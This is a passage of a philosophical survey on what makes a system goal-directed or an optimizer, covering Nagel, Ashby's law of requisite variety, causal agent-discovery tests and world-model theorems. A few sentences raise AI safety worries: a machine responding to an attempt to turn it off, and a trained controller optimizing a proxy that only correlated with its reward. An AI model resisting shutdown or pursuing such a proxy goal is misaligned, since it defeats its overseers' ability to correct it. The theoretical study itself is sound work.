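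Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, recalls an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener of a weapon that is organized to kill innocent people although its designers never meant it to. It may pursue them around every obstacle, and their deaths are of no value to anyone. Bedau treats value as a necessary condition for having a goal, though he doesn't say what else a goal requires. In a note, he allows that a system needn't actually be of value if an appropriate person believed or intended it to be, but nobody intended these deaths. His test would therefore deny that the weapon has the goal of killing these people, which seems to me a good reason to reject the test, at least for anyone who wants to predict what a machine will do.

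### Obstacles, errors and mistakes

Recent philosophers of biology mostly doubt that Nagel's condition can be repaired. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls it "somewhat obscure". In his view, no version of the systems approach can exclude the marble, pick out a single goal for each process, and also explain how a salmon can be heading for its home stream when the stream has dried up.

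He also questions the test cases. Nagel and his opponents assumed that they could tell by looking which processes have goals, and then tried to find a definition that matched. But the growth of a tadpole into a frog, the regrowth of a salamander's limb and the homing of a salmon work in different ways. Perhaps they seem alike only because people readily see purpose in things, even where there is none. If so, the intuition that a pendulum has no goal is weak evidence, and nearly all of Bedau's counterexamples depend on it. This is less of a problem for Flint, who is willing to go against the intuition about the ball.

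Okasha thinks that if goal-directed processes form a real category, they are probably united by something inside the system, such as an internal state that represents the goal and helps bring it about. On this view, we could say a system has a goal without first deciding which perturbations it has to withstand. The perturbations would matter only for how good it is at reaching the goal.

Tugby discusses the difficulty of saying what counts as an obstacle. As he states the systems approach, a disturbance is something that would prevent the outcome *if the system made no compensating changes*. This usefully excludes irrelevant perturbations, such as a change in the color of a billiard ball. But it relies on a comparison with a system whose compensation is switched off, and it's unclear what that would mean for the marble. The same question arises for Nagel's condition.

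The definition also has to cover goals that a system never reaches. If a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse comes out, we might still say that its goal is to catch a mouse, because it *would* catch one if one appeared. Tugby shows that this kind of test fails in the same ways as similar tests for properties such as fragility. The cat's owner might be ready to offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would then lose interest in the mouse it had been waiting for. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so the test wrongly counts getting cream as a goal of its crouching.

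The obvious repair is to add "unless there is an obstacle". Tugby objects that a list of all possible obstacles would never end, while defining an obstacle as whatever prevents the outcome makes the claim empty, since it then means only that the cat will catch the mouse unless something stops it. Kosoy's claim that a system recovers from any kick that leaves it in its basin has a similar problem. Tugby mentions a proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman for properties such as fragility, which requires the outcome in a suitable proportion of cases. This is the "most" reading of robustness, and it needs weights too. Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property that explains what a system would do under disturbance, instead of defining it by what the system would do.

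Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, object to any account that simply identifies goals with attractors. Whatever state an animal ended up in would then be its goal, so it could never fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. They still require a system to compensate for perturbations or to switch to another method when something blocks the first, but they also look at how the behavior begins and what happens when it stops. Someone who wants ginger ale at a party looks in the refrigerator, the pantry, a shop and then a café. If none of them has any, the person may give up in an orderly way and drink something else.

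On Flint's definition, a disturbance that keeps a system from its target only counts against calling it an optimizing system. For Barandiaran and Rama, such a failure can be evidence of a goal, depending on what the system does next. A marble knocked out of its bowl does nothing to get back in and doesn't turn to anything else, so its failure isn't evidence of a goal.

*Mind Everywhere*, a recent framework for goal-directedness in biology and beyond, also keeps the two traditional marks, and adds sensing, learning, using information and having several means to the same end. Its version of plasticity includes openness to a change of goal, which is close to what Flint calls retargetability. Under such a definition, a perturbation that gives the system a new target no longer counts simply as a failure.

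*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) starts from Nagel's formula for what a part contributes to a system's goal, and adds that the contribution has to be appropriate, timely and accurate. Its main example is blood clotting, which prevents dangerous blood loss after an injury. A short sequence of amino acids on the protein collagen, rather than the injury itself, activates the platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot. This sequence normally meets the blood only when a vessel is damaged. Hill and colleagues call such a stand-in a *marker*.

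Because the body responds to the marker and not to the injury, it can make mistakes. If a fatty deposit in an artery exposes the same sequence, a clot forms where there is no wound, and it may block the artery. Here the response occurs without the disturbance in an intact system, which looks like the best evidence for the independence that Nagel was after. It also suggests a gentler experiment than taking the system apart: disturbing the marker alone. For example, lifting the arms of a Watt governor by hand will slow an engine that was running at the right speed.

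But Hill and colleagues need a standard of correctness to call the clot in the artery a mistake, and they use what helps an organism survive. That brings their view close to Bedau's, and it provides no standard for the steam engine unless we take one from the people who use it.

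## Proposals for choosing the class

Nagel restricted how a system's response may depend on a disturbance, but he left open which disturbances the system must withstand. People in ecology, cybernetics and AI safety have since dealt with that question in four ways. Some specify the class of disturbances each time, and some accept every attractor and then grade the results. Others test systems with one special kind of disturbance, and some define optimization without mentioning disturbances.

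### Stating the class every time

In *From Metaphor to Measurement*, the ecologists Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) argue that any claim about resilience should specify "of what to what." They define resilience as how large a disturbance people and the ecosystem they depend on can tolerate before a different set of processes takes over. People also used the word as a loose metaphor for sustainability, and Carpenter and colleagues thought researchers had given too little attention to measuring resilience.

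Jen, in *Stable or Robust*, treats robustness as the persistence of some feature of a system, and argues that this requires us to look at the perturbations themselves. They often come several at a time, and they differ in kind from those that stability theory covers. To work out which ones matter, she looks at the assumptions about the environment that are implicit in the system, and at the system's evolutionary history.

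In the test cases, this approach replaces the question "is it an optimizer?" with statements anyone can check. A capped bottle keeps its water in when someone shakes it, but not when someone twists the cap. A ball reaches the valley floor after any shove that leaves it inside the rim. People who disagree about whether the cap is an optimizer can agree on these statements. We can still rank one system above another if it survives every perturbation the other survives and more, but many pairs can't be ranked this way.

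The main objection is that "optimizer" then no longer refers to a kind of thing. A list of the disturbances each system survives doesn't identify what a tree and a robot have in common that a bottle cap lacks. The list also covers only the disturbances on it, whereas AI safety researchers wanted the word to help predict how a machine would respond to obstacles nobody had tried yet, such as an attempt to turn it off.

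That is a real loss, but the prediction was never very safe. KataGo had beaten ordinary opponents in a huge number of games, yet weaker players could beat it with the ring attack. Naming the class is the best policy for an engineer who has to vouch for a particular machine, but it helps much less in deciding which machines to worry about.

### Accepting every attractor

Flint and Dovetail still use the term "optimization" but apply it broadly. Flint places the ball and the robot on the same spectrum, and Dovetail counts attractors as optimizers, though it focuses mainly on agents. This avoids having to defend an intuition about where optimization begins, and the systems that matter for AI risk are the ones that withstand a wide class of perturbations.

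Dovetail's *Optimization*, another page of the group's wiki, defines an optimizing system without reference to perturbations, as one whose state climbs a given ordering of states. An *optimizer* is a particular region of the system to which we can attribute the climb, if there is one. The page uses robustness and retargetability only to measure the strength of systems that contain an optimizer, so we need a perturbation class for that measurement but not to decide whether a system is optimizing.

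That makes it very easy for a system to count as optimizing. As *Defining optimization* acknowledges, someone could say that a system was optimizing for whatever it ended up doing. Dovetail doesn't regard this as a serious threat but expects a good definition to resolve it.

*Robust Constraint*, an unfinished essay, calls Flint's definition "way too lenient" because it includes a ball rolling downhill. According to the essay, such a notion would be acceptable only with a good theory or some evidence of its usefulness behind it. The essay instead proposes that a set of constraints *robustly constrains* a system for a time $t$ if every state that the constraints allow leads into the target after $t$ steps. But a ball that starts inside the rim meets this condition, given enough time to roll down, and so does water in a capped bottle. The proposed definition is at least as lenient as Flint's,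 and differs mainly in not calling what it includes "optimization".

The objection is partly about terminology. The more substantial question is whether a system needs anything that a ball lacks to withstand a wide class of perturbations.

### What a wide class demands

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby gave a partial answer in *Variety, constraint, and the law of requisite variety* (1968). His law limits how well a regulator can do with a given number of responses.

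Suppose someone moves the robot's vase to one of twelve places in a row on a shelf, and the robot is supposed to return it to place 1. The robot can only leave the vase where it is, shift it four places to the left or shift it eight. If it chooses as well as possible, it leaves the vase alone in places 1 to 4, shifts it by four from places 5 to 8, and shifts it by eight from places 9 to 12, so the vase can still end up in any of places 1 to 4.

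The robot cannot do better by choosing its responses differently. With twelve disturbances and three responses, it must use the same response for at least four of the disturbances. The same shift moves the vase from different starting places to different final places, so those four disturbances lead to four different outcomes. In general, if no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. To get the vase back to place 1 every time, the robot needs twelve responses. A single command, "one place left", is enough to provide them if the robot can repeat it up to eleven times.

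Now suppose the shelf slopes down to the left and is slippery. The vase slides to place 1 from anywhere, so twelve disturbances lead to one outcome without a robot. A bowl does the same for a marble. The law doesn't apply here because its condition fails: the slope gives the same outcome for different disturbances, since friction and gravity merge the paths. *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for this with an extra term:

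$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K.$$

The *variety* $V$ is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. $E$ is the outcomes, $D$ the disturbances, $R$ the responses, and $K$ the passive reduction in variety, which the page calls buffering. On the level shelf, $V(D)$ is 3.58 bits, $V(R)$ is 1.58 bits and $K$ is 0, so $V(E)$ is at least 2 bits, or four outcomes. On the sloping shelf, $K$ is 3.58 bits, so the law does not require a robot to do anything.

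A wide class of perturbations therefore requires varied responses only to the extent that the system's surroundings don't merge the disturbances. This suggests that we could grade a system by the number of disturbances that remain after subtracting $K$. That would be better than counting the disturbances it survives, since that count goes up when a bowl is made bigger. The bowl would score zero, and the robot's score would grow with the number of situations that call for different actions, which is roughly the gradient that *The ground of optimization* describes.

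To measure $K$, though, we have to know what would happen if the regulator always did the same thing, which requires knowing which part is the regulator. Flint wanted to avoid having to identify the regulator, and nobody knows how to identify it in his tree. A good response also counts toward the score regardless of where it came from. A machine with a printed table of twelve shifts fully meets Ashby's requirement, but the table is useless if someone moves the vase to a thirteenth place or oils the shelf so that every shift goes twice as far.

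### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses disturbances like oiling the shelf as a test. It counts a system as an agent if the system would change its *policy*, the rule by which it picks its actions, if those actions had different consequences. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size can also block a pipe very effectively, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

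Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time ($0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1$), and going left 30%. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time, the percentages swap, and a mouse that knows this goes left. If the cheese also moves, so that it is usually on the left, going right is best again. Two changes at once can hide the adaptation, so they vary one thing at a time.

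The changes have to last long enough for the mouse to learn about them, because researchers can infer nothing about its policy from a single unexpected slip. The test therefore uses changes of law and excludes kicks, which are most of the perturbations Flint applies to his examples.

Kenton and colleagues use a further test to separate the mouse's goal from the means it uses. They cut off all the effects of a variable, such as the mouse's position, and check whether the system's response survives. If it does, the system wasn't responding for the sake of those effects. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice once the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, so it cares about its position only because of the cheese.

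Kenton and colleagues don't discuss the ball, but this last check implies that it isn't an agent. Suppose the ball's action is the direction in which it pushes. If we reshape the ground so that the low side is on the left instead of the right, the ball pushes left, which looks like adaptation. But if we hold the ball still so that pushing can't move it, it still pushes toward whichever side we make lower. Its response doesn't depend on whether pushing has any effect. A robot that knew its pushes had no effect would have no reason to change their direction when the ground changed.

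Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change to the heater. They reach the same conclusions about a program trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding it for good results. The training process adapts to a change in the environment, but the finished program generally doesn't, because nothing updates it once training ends.

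**The bottle cap** fails for the same reason as the rock, because it doesn't grow when the bottle's neck is wider. The cap and its manufacturer together pass, which agrees with Filan's remark that whoever designed the cap did the optimizing.

This proposal also classifies the liver correctly. If good health stopped bringing in money, the liver's owner might look for another way to earn, but the liver would function as before.

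These verdicts are better than those of Flint's definition, and they come from a narrower class of perturbations with a reason behind it. But someone still has to choose which changes to make and how to inform the system of them. A person who doesn't know that the heater now cools will also keep switching it on. If we add a small circuit to the thermostat that reverses its switch whenever heating seems to make the room colder, it adapts to that change, but hardly anyone would say that the circuit turned it into an agent. Requiring a system to adapt to only one change would therefore count very simple devices as agents, while requiring it to adapt to every possible change would exclude people. The theorem that guarantees the method's correctness also assumes that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenters make, and that the experimenters can make a variable depend on its causes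 in any way they like, and no real experiment comes close to meeting these assumptions.

The results also depend on which variables the experimenters include. If they leave the cheese out of the model, the method labels the mouse's position as its goal. Kenton and colleagues call the choice of variables a frame, and accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on it. The method merges agents that share a goal into one, so it would presumably merge Filan and Shin.

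### What the widest classes imply

A system that copes with every change in a wide enough class must contain a good deal of knowledge, and two theorems make this precise.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision and whose *utility* is a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Their class of disturbances contains every *local intervention* on the variables of the environment and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value, shifting it or reversing it. Richens and Everitt chose these because they can be defined without knowing which variables cause which, so their theorem doesn't assume the causal knowledge it is meant to derive.

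The agent learns which intervention has happened, and its average utility may fall short of the best possible by at most $\delta$ under every intervention. This shortfall is its *regret*. According to the theorem, for almost all such tasks, an observer can use the agent's decisions to work out an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The model's errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small and vanish if the agent is optimal.

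In the simplest case, an agent bets on whether a light is on and gets 1 point if it is right. The light is on 80% of the time, but the observer doesn't know this. The observer asks what the agent would do if someone forced the light off with probability $q$ and otherwise left it alone. The light would then be on with probability $0.8(1-q)$, so an optimal agent switches its bet from "on" to "off" when this falls to one half, at $q = 0.375$. The observer recovers the 0.8 by dividing one half by $1 - 0.375$. If the agent is allowed a regret of up to 0.05, it may switch anywhere from $q = 0.344$ to $q = 0.406$, and the observer's estimate could be between 0.76 and 0.84.

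Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goals instead of the world. Their agent receives a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal in the class, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then its policy determines the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

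$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition that happens half the time and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.24 when $n$ is 11 and 0.024 when $n$ is 1,001. Even if the agent's chance of success is only a tenth of the best possible, the bound at $n = 1{,}001$ is 0.071. The proof again uses bets. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as "this action succeeds at most $k$ times in the next hundred tries" and "it succeeds more than $k$ times", and looks for the $k$ at which the agent switches from one to the other. Richens and colleagues also prove that if the goals reach only one step ahead, even an optimal agent's choices give no information about the probabilities.

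Few real agents do well on every goal, so Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) later proved a version that requires low regret only on average, covers agents that randomize their choices, and extends in part to worlds that the agent can't fully observe.

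Nayebi's argument also shows how the choice of class determines what the agent has to know. If one bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent with a regret of 5% can pick the wrong one at most 6.7% of the time. If the bets win 51% and 49% of the time, an agent that always picks the wrong one has a regret of only 3.9%. An agent has to learn a distinction only if a mistake about it would substantially raise its regret on some goal in the class. Nayebi concludes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that don't affect how well it does on its goals.

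These results are the best reason anyone has given for caring about wide classes. They don't choose a class, however, and they don't apply to physical systems in general:

- **They begin with an agent.** The theorems assume a division between agent and environment, a known set of actions, and an agent that can receive a new goal or news of a change. Nobody can hand a ball a new goal. A tree has much the same target all its life, and recovery toward a single target is not enough for either theorem.
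- **They leave the agent undisturbed.** Richens and Everitt exclude interventions that change the agent's decision, so an off switch or a flipped bit in a robot's memory falls outside the class.
- **They restrict the world.** Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only cases where the decision doesn't affect the part of the world that the utility depends on, as in a bet. They expect to be able to lift this, but it excludes a robot that carries a vase. The 2025 theorem allows actions to change the world, but every state must be reachable from every other, so it excludes a vase that can break.

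The knowledge may also be less impressive than the word "agent" suggests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) observes that the goals used in the 2025 proof only require the agent to tell which of two events is more likely when it moves at random, not to move around intelligently. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

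### Defining optimization by computation

Filan and Ngo would rather look for planning directly. Filan wanted a definition that someone could apply to a program's source code without running it, since much of the point is to avoid running dangerous optimizers. He worried that a training process selecting controllers for high reward could produce one that itself optimizes for something that only happened to correlate with the reward. Ngo's proposal is more demanding. Kenton and colleagues summarize his criteria for goal-directedness as self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility, and note that each is open to interpretation.

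This approach easily handles most of the test cases, because the ball, the cap and the liver don't plan, while a robot does, even if it is easy to switch off. The approach also separates optimizing badly from not optimizing. When someone overwrites the estimate in Flint's square-root program with 30, the program never reaches the square root of two, but it is still carrying out gradient descent. Filan could say so without changing his view of what the program is.

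But we also need perturbations to determine which computation a physical system is carrying out. Flint's program produces the estimates 1, 1.004, 1.008, 1.012 and so on. A recording could play back the same numbers without computing anything. We can tell them apart only by overwriting a number. If we replace 1.008 with 10, the program continues with 6.08, while the recording continues with 1.012.

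Overwriting the estimate isn't always enough to show whether a machine is doing gradient descent. A machine could look up each next estimate in a table that lists the correct one for every number the computer can represent. It would respond to every overwritten estimate just as the program does, without ever computing a slope. To tell them apart, we have to change the slope after the program computes it and before the program uses it. Whether the table-following machine counts as doing gradient descent then depends on which intermediate quantities the definition requires.

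We still have to choose a class of perturbations, but the choice is easier. An algorithm's description lists its variables and how each depends on the others, which specifies most of the perturbations to try, but not all. The program also stops behaving like gradient descent if someone alters its code, and we ignore this only because we treat the code as fixed.

Nobody has such a description of a neural network in advance. Richens and Everitt discuss an experiment on a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside the network. When they altered it, the network's predictions changed as if the pieces had moved, even for positions unlike any in its training. This is much better evidence that the network represents the board than a correlation between its internal state and the board would be.

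Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence risks circular reasoning. They argue that requiring a network to respond sensibly to changes in its supposed world model comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model. The warning seems fair if a sensible response is both part of the definition of having a model and the proof that the network has one. The problem is less worrying in an experiment, because the predictions could have failed to change. But the experimenters still had to decide which representations to alter, by how much, and what would count as a sensible response.
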